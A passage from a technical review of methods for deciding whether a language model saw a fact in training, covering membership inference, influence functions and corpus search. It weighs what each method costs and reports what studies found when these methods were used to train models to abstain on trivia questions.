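| Hayes and colleagues | GPT-2-style models, 10 million to 1 billion | LiRA | 0.55–0.70 |

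None of the results from Wang and colleagues was significantly better than chance. The higher scores on OLMo 2 could reflect its larger models or different text. They could also reflect Shi and colleagues' decision to discard non-members that shared many phrases with the corpus. In practice, unseen texts often share phrases with the corpus, which makes them harder to tell from members.

LiRA shows that a model retains some trace of individual documents after a single pass through its data, but the trace is faint and not always easier to detect in larger models. When each model trained on an amount of text suited to its size, LiRA reached an AUROC of 0.70 for an 85-million-parameter model and 0.55 for the largest, which had about a billion parameters. When all the models trained on the same documents, the trace was easier to detect in the larger ones. All of them were far smaller than today's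 leading models, so it is hard to predict how well LiRA would work on those.

Even LiRA's most confident judgements were often wrong. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores for one model, 287 weren't members. For many documents, the chance of correctly identifying a member was close to 50%. It also varied considerably when Hayes and colleagues retrained the models with the data in a different random order, so a document's classification could change from one run to the next. Long documents, and those used late in training, were usually easier to detect.

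#### Repetition makes detection easier

The tests work much better on text that a model was trained on several times. Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes over the same documents, and LiRA's AUROC rose from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the last. Ke and colleagues repeatedly trained a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model on 56 Wikipedia passages and held out 55 others. The gap between the two groups' average losses grew from an initial 0.04 to 0.94 after eight passes and 2.6 after sixteen.

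Fine-tuning data is also easier to detect, partly because there is less of it. Hallinan and colleagues found that a plain loss threshold had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 on the data used to fine-tune the TÜLU models. The non-members came from other instruction datasets, though, so differences in style may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

A copy of the model from before fine-tuning makes a particularly good reference. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tested fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. On two models, its test reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.94 with the earlier copies as references, but only 0.61 and 0.64 without them. This is of limited use for exposure labels because models learn almost all their facts during pretraining, and no comparable copy exists from before that stage.

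### A text is not a fact

The decision to abstain depends on whether the model encountered a fact anywhere in training, but even a perfect membership test shows only whether a particular text was in the corpus. It could show that one biography of Dante was missing, but thousands of other pages may give his birthplace. To conclude that a model never encountered the fact, a developer would have to test every text that might state it, in every language. Without the corpus, there is no complete list of those texts.

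Writing a new sentence for the test doesn't solve this. "Dante was born in Florence" will have a low loss if the model has learned his birthplace from any page. The test then mostly measures the probability the model assigns to the answer, much like the log-probability that Zhang, Gotti and colleagues used to predict hallucinations. That may be useful, but it is evidence of what the model has learned rather than what was in the corpus, so a label based on it would be closer to a behavioural label than to an exposure label.

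If a fact appears on only one page and the developer knows which page, testing whether that page was in the training data also tests whether the model was exposed to the fact. For example, an obscure poet's date of birth might appear only in a local newspaper's obituary. But pages that occur only once in the training data are the hardest to detect.

Detecting that a page was in the training data wouldn't show that the model could state a fact from it. Hayes and colleagues took the 713 training documents that LiRA had correctly ranked among its top 1,000, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50 exactly. Even the most easily reproduced document would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Reproducing 50 tokens is much harder than recalling one fact, but the result shows that a model can retain a detectable trace of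 a text without being able to repeat it.

### When the test finds nothing

A test result that shows no sign of membership matters most for an exposure label of "abstain". Most membership tests are designed to find members with few false alarms, and with a strict threshold they miss nearly all members. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the six tests that Wang and colleagues tried detected between 0.6% and 2.5% of members.

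Suppose a test flags 2% of members and 1% of non-members in a set of 10,000 texts. Suppose also that 5.3% of the texts are non-members, which matches the share of questions for which Kusuma and colleagues found no supporting document.

| | Seen in training | Unseen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as members | 189 | 5 | 194 |
| Not flagged | 9,281 | 525 | 9,806 |
| Total | 9,470 | 530 | 10,000 |

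Of the 9,806 texts that the test didn't flag, 525 are unseen, or about 5.4%. Before the test, the figure was 5.3%. If a developer labelled every unflagged text "abstain", more than 94% of those labels would contradict the training data. By Bayes' rule, the calculation is

P(unseen | not flagged) = (0.053 × 0.99) / (0.053 × 0.99 + 0.947 × 0.98) ≈ 0.054

A flag is a little more informative, because about 97% of flagged texts are members, compared with 94.7% of all texts. But only 2% of texts are flagged, and a flag supports the label "answer", which nearly all of them would get anyway.

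It would make more sense to label only texts with unusually weak signs of membership "abstain". If the developer accepts wrongly labelling 5% of members, a test with an AUROC of 0.70, roughly the best that LiRA achieved after a single pass, would correctly label about 18% of non-members. This assumes that the test's scores for members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. Applied to the same 10,000 texts, the test would label about 474 seen texts and 97 unseen ones "abstain", so 83% of those labels would still be wrong.

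Combining test results for many texts about one fact could help. Suppose a developer has 100 texts stating a fact, and the model saw either all of them or none. If a test flags 2% of members and 1% of non-members, and its errors are independent, it would flag none of the 100 texts with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, if the model had seen them. If the model had seen none, the probability would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Getting no flags would therefore raise the chance that the texts were unseen from 5.3% to only about 13%. The true gain would probably be smaller, because texts about the same subject tend to be predictable or unpredictable together, so real errors aren't independent.

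Choosing a threshold is also difficult when a model's training corpus is secret. To check that a threshold flags 1% of non-members, a developer needs known non-members that resemble the texts being tested. Newly written texts are certainly unseen, but their later dates can again distort the results. Shi and colleagues found that tests trained on known members and non-members became less accurate on new kinds of text.

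### The cost of reference models

LiRA's better results require much more computation. With 128 reference models of the same size as the target, each trained on a similar amount of text, an attack takes about 128 times as much computation as training the target did. Hayes and colleagues trained their largest models on about 20 billion tokens each, so one set of reference models would process roughly 2.6 trillion tokens. The set needs to be trained only once to test any document in the pool, but nobody could afford to train 128 copies of a leading model for this purpose.

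Fewer reference models give worse results. For a 140-million-parameter model, LiRA's AUROC was 0.59 with four reference models and 0.68 with 64, and going from 128 to 256 barely changed it. A related test, RMIA, reached 0.64 with only four reference models by also comparing each text with a large sample of other texts, but it improved less than LiRA as the number of models grew.

Wu and Cao note that a reference model must closely resemble the target, and that people without inside knowledge will struggle to reproduce the target's data and training. The developer has this knowledge but little need for the test, because indexing and searching the corpus takes far less compute than running LiRA.

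### Estimating frequency from a model's internal representations

If a model's weights are public but its training corpus isn't, one can instead estimate how often a name or a pair of names appeared in the corpus. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes this estimate from how the model represents facts internally.

As a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns the name into a list of numbers, s, and many layers later produces another list, o, from which it predicts "trumpet". The steps in between are complicated, but a simple linear formula sometimes gives a good approximation:

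o ≈ Ws + b

Here W is a grid of numbers and b is a list of numbers. Merullo and colleagues estimate both from eight examples of musicians and their instruments, then test the formula on other musicians. They check whether it gives the same answer as the full model, and whether they can use it to change the model's representation of Miles Davis so that the model predicts "guitar".

The second check succeeded more often for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together more often in the training data. Its success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the average co-occurrence count. For the two models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, the formula worked almost perfectly once the average count reached about 1,000 to 2,000, while a 1-billion-parameter model needed about 4,400.

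Merullo and colleagues then trained a statistical model on OLMo, whose corpus is public, to predict word counts in the corpus from how well the formula worked. They applied it to GPT-J, treating its corpus as secret, and compared the predictions with real counts from that corpus, the Pile. For the objects of facts, such as "trumpet", 65% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when predicting from the language model's answer probabilities and accuracy, and 31% when always predicting the average.

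Co-occurrence counts would be more useful for exposure labels, but they were harder to predict. When the researchers trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, 68% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 67% for always predicting the average. The gap was wider when they trained on OLMo and tested on GPT-J, at 76% against 57%, but the margins of error overlapped.

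Individual estimates could be far off. The method predicted that "Boötes", the constellation containing the star Arcturus, appeared 974,550 times in GPT-J's training data, when the true count was 2,817. For Princess Diana, whose true count was 27,094, it predicted 5,826 for the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 for the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother.

The method also relies on traces of what the model has learned, so it could mistake a common fact that the model learned badly for a rare one. The researchers did not test whether it can tell a fact that appears on one page from one that appears on none, which is the distinction that matters most for an exposure label. They left out names and pairs that appeared no more than once, and an error of a factor of ten is far too large to make that distinction.

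## Influence functions: tracing an answer to training documents

Influence functions start from a model's answer and estimate which training texts made that answer more likely, whereas membership inference tests whether the model trained on a given text. Calculating influence requires the model's weights and training data, so only the model's developers and researchers who work with fully open models can use this method.

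Ideally, we would delete one document, retrain the model, and see how much less probable the answer became. Doing this for every document could take hundreds of millions of training runs. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) traces the idea to a 1974 statistics paper. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

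### Deriving the formula

The loss on a text is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each of the model's weights, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A query is a question together with the answer we want to trace. Let g_q be the gradient for the query and g_z the gradient for a training document z.

1. Training looks for the weights that minimize the average loss over n documents. At the minimum, the documents' gradients average to zero. Otherwise, some small change to the weights would lower the loss further.
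2. Suppose document z now counts slightly more than the others, by an amount ε. This adds ε g_z to the average gradient, so the weights have to shift until the total is zero again.
3. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian, H, a grid of numbers that describes how the average gradient changes as the weights move. Shifting the weights by Δ changes the average gradient by HΔ. Setting HΔ = −ε g_z gives Δ = −ε H⁻¹g_z.
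4. That shift changes the query's loss by about g_qᵀΔ, where ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.
5. Deleting z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the deletion raises the query's loss by about (1/n) g_qᵀH⁻¹g_z.

The factor 1/n is the same for every document. Leaving it out gives the influence score:

influence of z on q = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

A positive score means the document made the answer more likely, and a negative score means less likely. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for how easily each weight moves. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply along one weight as along another, the same push moves the first weight only a hundredth as far.

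A model with one weight, θ, gives an example small enough to check. It completes only the sentence "Dante was born in", assigning probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) to "Florence" and 1 − p to "Ravenna", where Dante died. Eight of its ten training sentences end in "Florence" and two wrongly end in "Ravenna", so training brings p to 0.8.

With one weight, each gradient is a single number. It is p − 1 = −0.2 for a sentence that says Florence and p = 0.8 for one that says Ravenna. The Hessian is p(1 − p) = 0.16. If the query is the correct answer, "Florence", the scores are

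Florence sentence: (−0.2) × (1/0.16) × (−0.2) = 0.25

Ravenna sentence: (−0.2) × (1/0.16) × 0.8 = −1

Dividing by ten gives the predicted effect of deleting one sentence. This model is easy to retrain, so we can compare the predictions with the actual effects.

| Deleted sentence | Predicted change in the loss on "Florence" | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| One that says Florence | +0.025 | +0.028 |
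| One that says Ravenna | −0.100 | −0.105 |

### What real networks change

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Developers rarely train them all the way to a minimum, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. The standard remedies make the calculation possible but change what it estimates, so the score no longer corresponds exactly to the effect of deleting a document.

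Even a perfect estimate of the effect of that deletion would have limits. Retraining a large network in a different random order also changes its outputs, which can hide the effect of one document. Scores for single documents can also fail to show the effect of a group. If 99 sentences out of 100 give Florence as the answer and the other gives Ravenna, deleting any one of the 99 makes almost no difference, but deleting all of them would leave the model answering Ravenna.

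The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. The gradients are also large, since each document's gradient has one number for every weight. Researchers therefore compress each gradient with a random projection, which mixes its billions of numbers into a far shorter list while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. Many also rescale the gradients to the same magnitude, so that each score is a cosine between −1 and 1 and documents with very large gradients don't dominate every ranking.

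Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods that differ mainly in how they replace the Hessian.

| Method | How it treats curvature |
|---|---|
| GradSim | Ignores it and measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction |
| TrackStar | Estimates it from how the compressed gradients vary together, and plays down patterns that many queries share, such as the phrase "was born in" |
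| K-FAC | Approximates it one layer at a time, using two small grids in place of a huge one |

K-FAC takes far less space than the full Hessian. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces this with two matrices of a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. This approximation assumes that the inputs and those gradients vary independently. A refinement called EK-FAC partly corrects for this but requires another pass through the data.

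### Finding the text that states a fact

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built an early test of whether such methods can find the source of a fact. To know the source of each fact, they picked facts that the model mT5 got wrong, then fine-tuned it on Wikipedia sentences that stated them. If mT5 got a fact right afterwards, it had presumably learned the fact from those sentences.

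The full formula required too much computation, so they used a simpler method, TracIn, which adds up the similarity between the query's gradient and the training sentence's gradient at several points in training. They compared it with BM25, a keyword search method that doesn't use the model. Each method ranked a few hundred candidate sentences per fact and scored 1 if a correct sentence came first, ½ if the highest-ranked correct sentence came second, and so on.

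BM25 averaged 0.78, while TracIn scored 0.62 at best, even after the researchers tuned it extensively. One likely reason is saturation. When a model already predicts a fact well, its loss and gradient are close to zero, which leaves little for a gradient method to trace. Real sentences also tend to share words with the query, which suits BM25.

To remove both problems, Akyürek and colleagues repeated the test with made-up facts about things like "entity-4", which also appeared under names such as "IV-entity". TracIn ranked a correct sentence first every time, while BM25 averaged 0.88. So gradients can reveal where a fact came from, at least when the fact is new to the model and the list of candidates is short.

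Two years later, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched an entire pretraining corpus. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, which came to 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their new method, TrackStar, then ranked every passage for each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They used a second language model to judge whether the highest-ranked passages stated the fact, and this model was wrong on 11–13% of the passages that people checked.

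They also measured how much the passages affected the model. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The last column of the table gives the average change over the top ten passages for each fact.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
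| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko, a neural search model | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The keyword method was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar was much better at finding passages that influence the model's answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while training on the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

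The second measure favours TrackStar because a training step moves the weights along a passage's gradient, and TrackStar selects passages whose gradients resemble the query's. The extra step also comes after pretraining, so it can't show which passages originally taught the model the fact. Chang and colleagues used this measure because deleting passages and retraining an 8-billion-parameter model was infeasible.

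The passages TrackStar ranks highest suggest how the model fills gaps in its knowledge. The model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa". The top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopian human rights, and the second was a comment on a third Alemayehu's song, which had "Addis Ababa" in its title. The model may simply have associated an Ethiopian name with Ethiopia's capital. Such partial matches were more common for rarer facts. Other results were noise, such as the top passage for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, which advertised a podcast about comics and a film sequel.

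With larger models and longer training, more of the influential passages stated the fact, which brought the two goals closer together. The share also depended on how common the fact was. For the 8-billion-parameter model, close to 40% of the passages TrackStar chose stated the fact when 100 to 1,000 passages matched it, but the share was lower for facts with at least 10,000 matches. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to badly formed questions and partly to saturation, in which a model learns very common facts early and their gradients are small by the end of training.

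### Checking influence by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions against models they had retrained without the relevant text. They trained a 356-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tested it on BEAR, the multiple-choice set that Christoph and colleagues used. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the correct answer first, out of about 32 options on average, for all three wordings of the question.

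Many BEAR facts barely appear in Wikipedia, so the researchers focused on the 3,221 whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences. The model had learned 659 of these (20.5%). The researchers then removed every sentence they could find that named both entities of a learned fact. They also removed sentences that named only one of the two, unless that entity had at least 30,000 mentions, because deleting every sentence about France, for example, would have changed the corpus too much. In total they removed 1.2% of the sentences, then trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

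| Training text | Supported facts | Learned by first model | Lost after filtering | Kept after filtering | Newly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 659 | 261 | 398 | 158 |
| Common Corpus | 601 | 113 | 52 | 61 | 30 |

After retraining without the supporting sentences, the model still got 398 of the 659 facts learned from Wikipedia right, or about 60%. The share was 54% for Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. An exposure label based on sentences that name both entities would be "abstain" for all 659 Wikipedia facts, including the 398 that the retrained model got right.

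Some of those 398 are probably educated guesses. A model that favours a common answer will choose it in all three wordings, so the strict test doesn't rule out such guesses. The corpus also still contained sentences about the most frequently mentioned entities and sentences that used names missing from the researchers' lists. Nadkarni and colleagues similarly found that models could still learn facts without training on the documents that named both entities.

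The facts that became correct are a reason to interpret the losses cautiously. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing text about one fact can remove a competing answer to another. For instance, if the model forgets Warsaw, Prague may become its top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models also saw their training text in different orders, and there was only one of each, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance.

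The researchers next tested whether influence functions could pick out the removed sentences. They used only the facts the second model had lost, since the removed text had evidently mattered for those. For each fact, each method ranked a pool containing that fact's sentences and 5 million others. To focus on the fact itself, the researchers subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one.

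With the best method, TrackStar, at most 26% of the top ten sentences named both entities for the Wikipedia model, and at most 35% did for the Common Corpus model. The full Wikipedia corpus has about 39 times as many sentences as the sample, so searching all of it would probably give worse results. The same methods did much better on some grammatical patterns, such as "There are few cars", where up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern.

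The other highly ranked sentences often contained part of the fact. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences named only one of the fact's entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. Some sentences contained the relation, such as "capital of", but neither entity. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the rescaling of gradients, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text.

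Unlike in the study by Chang and colleagues, BM25 did worse here than the best influence method. This was largely because the researchers subtracted each sentence's score for the wrong answer from its score for the correct one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the subtraction cancels the shared words and leaves a search for "France". BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by their score for the correct answer alone.

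### Why low influence doesn't mean a fact is unlearned

Low influence scores for every document are not a sound reason for a developer to label a question "abstain". The more text supports a fact, the less the model depends on any one piece of it. In the one-weight model, when eight of the ten sentences say Florence, each of the eight scores 0.25. When 99 out of 100 say Florence, the model is far more confident of the fact, but each of the 99 scores only 0.01.

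A single training sentence can influence a wrong answer more than a right one. If the query is "Ravenna", the two mistaken sentences in the original example each score 0.8 × (1/0.16) × 0.8 = 4, 16 times the score of a Florence sentence for the correct answer. The model gives "Ravenna" a low probability, so each sentence that supports it has a large influence.

Rescaling the scores to cosines doesn't help, because a cosine keeps the direction of a document's effect on the model but discards its size. With a single weight, every Florence sentence then scores 1 as an influence on "Florence", whether there are eight of them or 99.

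Influence scores are useful for ranking documents for one query, but some document always ranks first. If a question is about a poet who never existed, a passage about another poet or a similar name will still come top. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 wrong answers and found influential passages for them too. When asked what language "Présent" is in, the model answered "English", and one of the top passages repeated the notice that an entry was "only available in English". For 28.5% of the wrong answers, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were actually correct, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the reference answer was "comedian".

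No single cut-off for influence scores could separate learned facts from unlearned ones. Sindlinger and colleagues compared ways of applying K-FAC on 16 queries about grammar, and the sentence rankings from one method correlated with those from the others at only 0.20 to 0.75. Scores also change as training continues, because both the gradients and the Hessian change. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore avoid comparing scores from different versions of a model.

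A more promising rule would ignore the scores and check whether any of the top ten passages states the fact, though keyword search is better suited to this than TrackStar. BM25, a keyword search method, found such a passage for 84.5% of facts, while TrackStar found one for 51.5%. For at least 33% of the facts, the corpus contained a supporting passage but TrackStar's top ten did not include one. BM25 also needs only a small fraction of the computation.

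### What tracing costs

Chang and colleagues stored 65,536 numbers for each passage in C4, which produced an 87-terabyte index. The index uses about 540 bytes per token, compared with seven for the suffix array that Liu and colleagues used to count exact strings. At 540 bytes per token, an index for OLMo 2's corpus of roughly 4 trillion tokens would need more than 2,000 terabytes.

Calculating a passage's gradient also takes about as much computation as training on it once. Indexing all of C4 therefore took roughly half as much computation as training the model, which was trained on the same text twice. The index can be used for any number of questions, but only for that model. A suffix array depends only on the corpus, so it works for every model trained on that corpus.

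Newer methods need less storage or computing time. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a more compact way to store gradients, in which the space per layer grows with the square root of the number of values kept rather than with the number itself. The paper reports building a reusable index for a model with 70 billion parameters, though the index covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples rather than a pretraining corpus. The method in *STRIDE* (2026) took 9.9 hours to score the 18.2 billion tokens used to pretrain a model with 1.38 billion parameters. Some older methods were too slow to finish at that size.

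Checking influence scores can take far more computation than calculating them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how small models learn grammar. Calculating the scores took 190 GPU-hours, while training 275 models, nearly all of them to test whether the influential sentences mattered, took about 5,700 hours on faster GPUs. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours in all, with models more than a thousand times smaller than the largest open ones. A developer of a leading model would have to rely on scores that nobody could verify this way.

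### Tracing abstention to fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so computing the scores and retraining are both practical. Luo and colleagues applied influence functions to 64,000 fine-tuning examples to find out which ones lead a model to abstain. They used four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The queries were 300 questions paired with replies that declined to answer, so a high score meant that an example made such replies more probable.

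The study's questions mostly had no known answer or rested on a false premise. One was how long it would be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. No training corpus could settle that, so the right reply is the same for every model. But when a model hasn't learned a fact, the question still has an answer, and another model may know it. The study therefore concerns how models learn to abstain, not how to tell which facts a model has failed to learn.

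The examples with extreme scores often contained unanswerable questions. One with a high score paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. In one with a low score, the question was whether two obscure pieces of music were similar or "not something you know", and the reply was a comparison of them anyway.

Luo and colleagues selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, each group 2.5% of the dataset. They then retrained the models after deleting one group or counting it twice. Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of such changes, at least when the changes are small. But the results were weak and inconsistent, and abstention sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Changing the examples' weight or the number selected didn't produce a reliable pattern.

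The researchers got much better results when they kept each selected question and replaced its reply with a refusal, such as a statement that the model couldn't verify the question's premises. The table shows how often each retrained model abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random replies rewritten | Highest-scoring replies rewritten | Lowest-scoring replies rewritten |
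|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the same number of random replies had much less effect, so the scores identified useful replies to rewrite. In three of the four models, rewriting the lowest-scoring group worked better. Many of the original replies in that group answered questions that called for a refusal, so rewriting them replaced bad training examples with good ones. Replacing the selected replies with statements of willingness to answer made the models abstain less.

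The gains came with some over-refusal. Rewriting the lowest-scoring replies reduced the share of OLMo 2 7B's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions from 77.0% to 67.7%. The improvement was largest on the kinds of question used to calculate the scores. On questions that merely lacked necessary context, rewriting the selected replies was often less effective than rewriting random ones. Training on refusals to unanswerable questions may therefore do little for questions about obscure facts, which usually contain no false premise or other sign that the model should decline.

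A developer might not need to calculate the scores on a large model. Luo and colleagues used the ranking from OLMo 2 1B to choose which replies to rewrite for the other three models. The effect varied in size but was generally much larger than that of random selection.

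## Training abstention on labels drawn from the training data

Luo and colleagues mostly studied questions that no model can answer. Kusuma and colleagues studied the harder case of ordinary trivia, where the right reply depends on what a particular model knows. They searched a model's training corpus for each fact, trained the model on the resulting exposure labels, and measured how well it answered and refused.

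### How the corpus search set the labels

The model was Pythia-12B, trained on about 207 billion tokens of the deduplicated Pile, and the questions came from TriviaQA. Kusuma and colleagues searched in two stages for a document that supplied the answer to each question, and labeled the question "abstain" if they found none.

1. GPT-4o-mini picked out the names in the question. A keyword search then found documents containing both those names and an accepted answer, such as "Dante" and "Florence". Llama 3.1 8B read up to 100 of these documents, along with the question and answer, and judged whether each one was enough to get the answer. A single "yes" changed the label to "answer".
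2. If Llama rejected every document, a second search looked for passages close in meaning to the question, which could find a page that calls the poet "Alighieri". Llama judged the ten closest.

The resulting dataset, TIP-TriviaQA, has 10,672 test questions with a supporting document, which Kusuma and colleagues call answerable, and 594 without one.

Building the keyword index took two hours on one processor. Building the index for searching by meaning took ten days on three A100 GPUs, or 720 GPU-hours. At that rate, indexing OLMo 2's 4 trillion tokens would take about 14,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning Pythia on the finished labels took only six GPU-hours.

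Ten university students checked Llama's judgements on 700 combinations of question, answer and document, and agreed with 82.8% of them. Pairs of students agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, so some cases were hard for people too. These figures are for single documents, but errors can add up across documents because one "yes" is enough to label a question "answer". If Llama had a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each unsuitable document, independently of the others, a question with 20 unsuitable documents and no suitable one would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of being labelled "answer".

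### The fine-tuned models rarely refused

Kusuma and colleagues compared several ways of using the labels. The simplest was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the reference answer to supported questions and "I don't know" to the rest. Preference tuning then trained the fine-tuned model further on pairs of better and worse replies. In best-of-ten, a second model picked the best of ten replies. They also ran R-Tuning with exposure labels instead of its usual behavioural ones. As a baseline, they prompted the original Pythia to say "I don't know" when it didn't know.

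They scored precision, the share of attempted questions that the model got right, and recall, the share of supported questions that it got right. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). An answer had to match a reference exactly, and any answer to an unsupported question counted as wrong, even a correct guess.

These scores also let us calculate how often each model refused. Prompted Pythia had a recall of 31.32%, so it correctly answered 0.3132 × 10,672 ≈ 3,342 questions. Its precision was 30.26%, so it attempted 3,342/0.3026 ≈ 11,046 questions and refused the other 220. The same calculation gives the last two columns below.

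| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 30.3% | 31.3% | 30.8 | 3,342 | about 220 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3% | 40.3% | 39.8 | 4,299 | about 310 |
| Best-of-ten | 21.2% | 22.2% | 21.7 | 2,370 | about 110 |
| Preference tuning | 39.0% | 41.2% | 40.1 | 4,397 | fewer than 10 |
| R-Tuning | 39.1% | 41.2% | 40.1 | 4,398 | about 10 |
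| RETAIN | 62.8% | 54.9% | 58.6 | 5,855 | about 1,950 |

Excluding RETAIN, which also searches the corpus when it answers, the best methods reached an F1 of about 40, nearly ten points higher than prompting. They improved by giving about 1,000 more correct answers. Almost none of the gain came from refusing, and two of the methods refused less than the untrained model. Some of the additional correct answers may only show that the models learned to reply in the short form that exact matching requires. After supervised fine-tuning, a more lenient score that gives credit for partly matching answers rose by 6.7 points, compared with 9.0 for the strict score.

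Training put little pressure on the models to learn to abstain, because only 1,770 of the 37,790 training questions (4.7%) were labeled "abstain". A model that always answered would match more than 95% of the labels.

Refusing every unsupported question would also have raised precision only slightly. If prompted Pythia had refused all 594 and replied to everything else as before, it would still have had 3,342 correct answers. It would have attempted between 10,452 and 10,672 questions, depending on how many of its original 220 refusals were on supported questions. Its precision would therefore have risen from 30.3% to between 31.3% and 32.0%, and more than 7,000 of its answers would still have been wrong.

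With perfect abstention by behaviour, Pythia would refuse exactly the questions it gets wrong. Its precision would be 100% and its F1 would rise to 47.7, compared with at most 31.7 for perfect abstention by exposure. No real label set is perfectly accurate, but the comparison shows that few of Pythia's errors involve facts missing from its corpus.

Every fine-tuned model in the experiment used exposure labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether Pythia would have done better with behavioural labels on the same questions.

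### Refusing a question or looking up the answer

RETAIN, the system that scored 58.6, searches the training corpus for the ten passages closest in meaning to each question. A copy of Pythia, fine-tuned as a classifier, then predicts whether each passage is enough to answer the question, this time without seeing the answer. A second fine-tuned copy answers from the first passage that the classifier accepts. If the classifier rejects all ten, the system replies "I don't know".

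Kusuma and colleagues also tested the system with some parts missing.

| System | F1 | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Pythia | 30.8 | 3,342 | about 220 |
| With a retrieved passage | 40.0 | 4,386 | fewer than 10 |
| With a passage and the classifier | 46.6 | 4,653 | about 1,950 |
| With a passage, the classifier and the trained answerer | 58.6 | 5,855 | about 1,950 |

Giving Pythia a passage to read raised F1 by nine points, as much as fine-tuning on the labels did, with almost no refusals. The final step trained the model to use the passage, which added another 12 points without changing the number of refusals. Only the classifier made the system refuse more, and it also helped choose a better passage.

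RETAIN gave about 4,240 fewer wrong answers than prompted Pythia. It gave about 2,510 more correct answers and refused about 1,730 more questions, so more than half of the improvement came from correct answers. At least 1,350 of its refusals were on questions with a supporting document, since only 594 questions had none. RETAIN evidently refuses when its search fails to find a useful passage. That is sensible for a system that retrieves text before answering, but it differs from refusing because the fact was missing from the model's training data.

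The same approach works on questions that nobody can answer. On HoneSet, a collection of 930 such questions, RETAIN refused 87.6%, more than any of the other methods.

Kusuma and colleagues argue that a model makes better use of text it has already seen in training. When they gave RETAIN a known supporting document from Pythia's corpus, F1 reached 68.3, compared with 60.6 for the document that TriviaQA supplies. But the corpus documents had passed Llama's check that they contained enough information to answer the question, while TriviaQA's creators matched documents to questions automatically. A fairer test would use unseen documents that pass the same check.

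### What the 94.7% figure measures

Kusuma and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 94.7% they report for the questions that fail Cheng and colleagues' behavioural test. The figure equals the share of supported questions in the whole test set.

This would be an odd coincidence if Cheng and colleagues had first removed the questions that Pythia can answer. Prompted Pythia got 3,342 questions right, all of which have a supporting document. Removing those would leave 7,924 questions, of which 7,330, or 92.5%, are supported. Their rule requires ten correct replies out of ten, so fewer questions would be removed and the supported share would be higher. But it would reach 94.7% only if Pythia passed no more than about 160 of the 11,266 questions.

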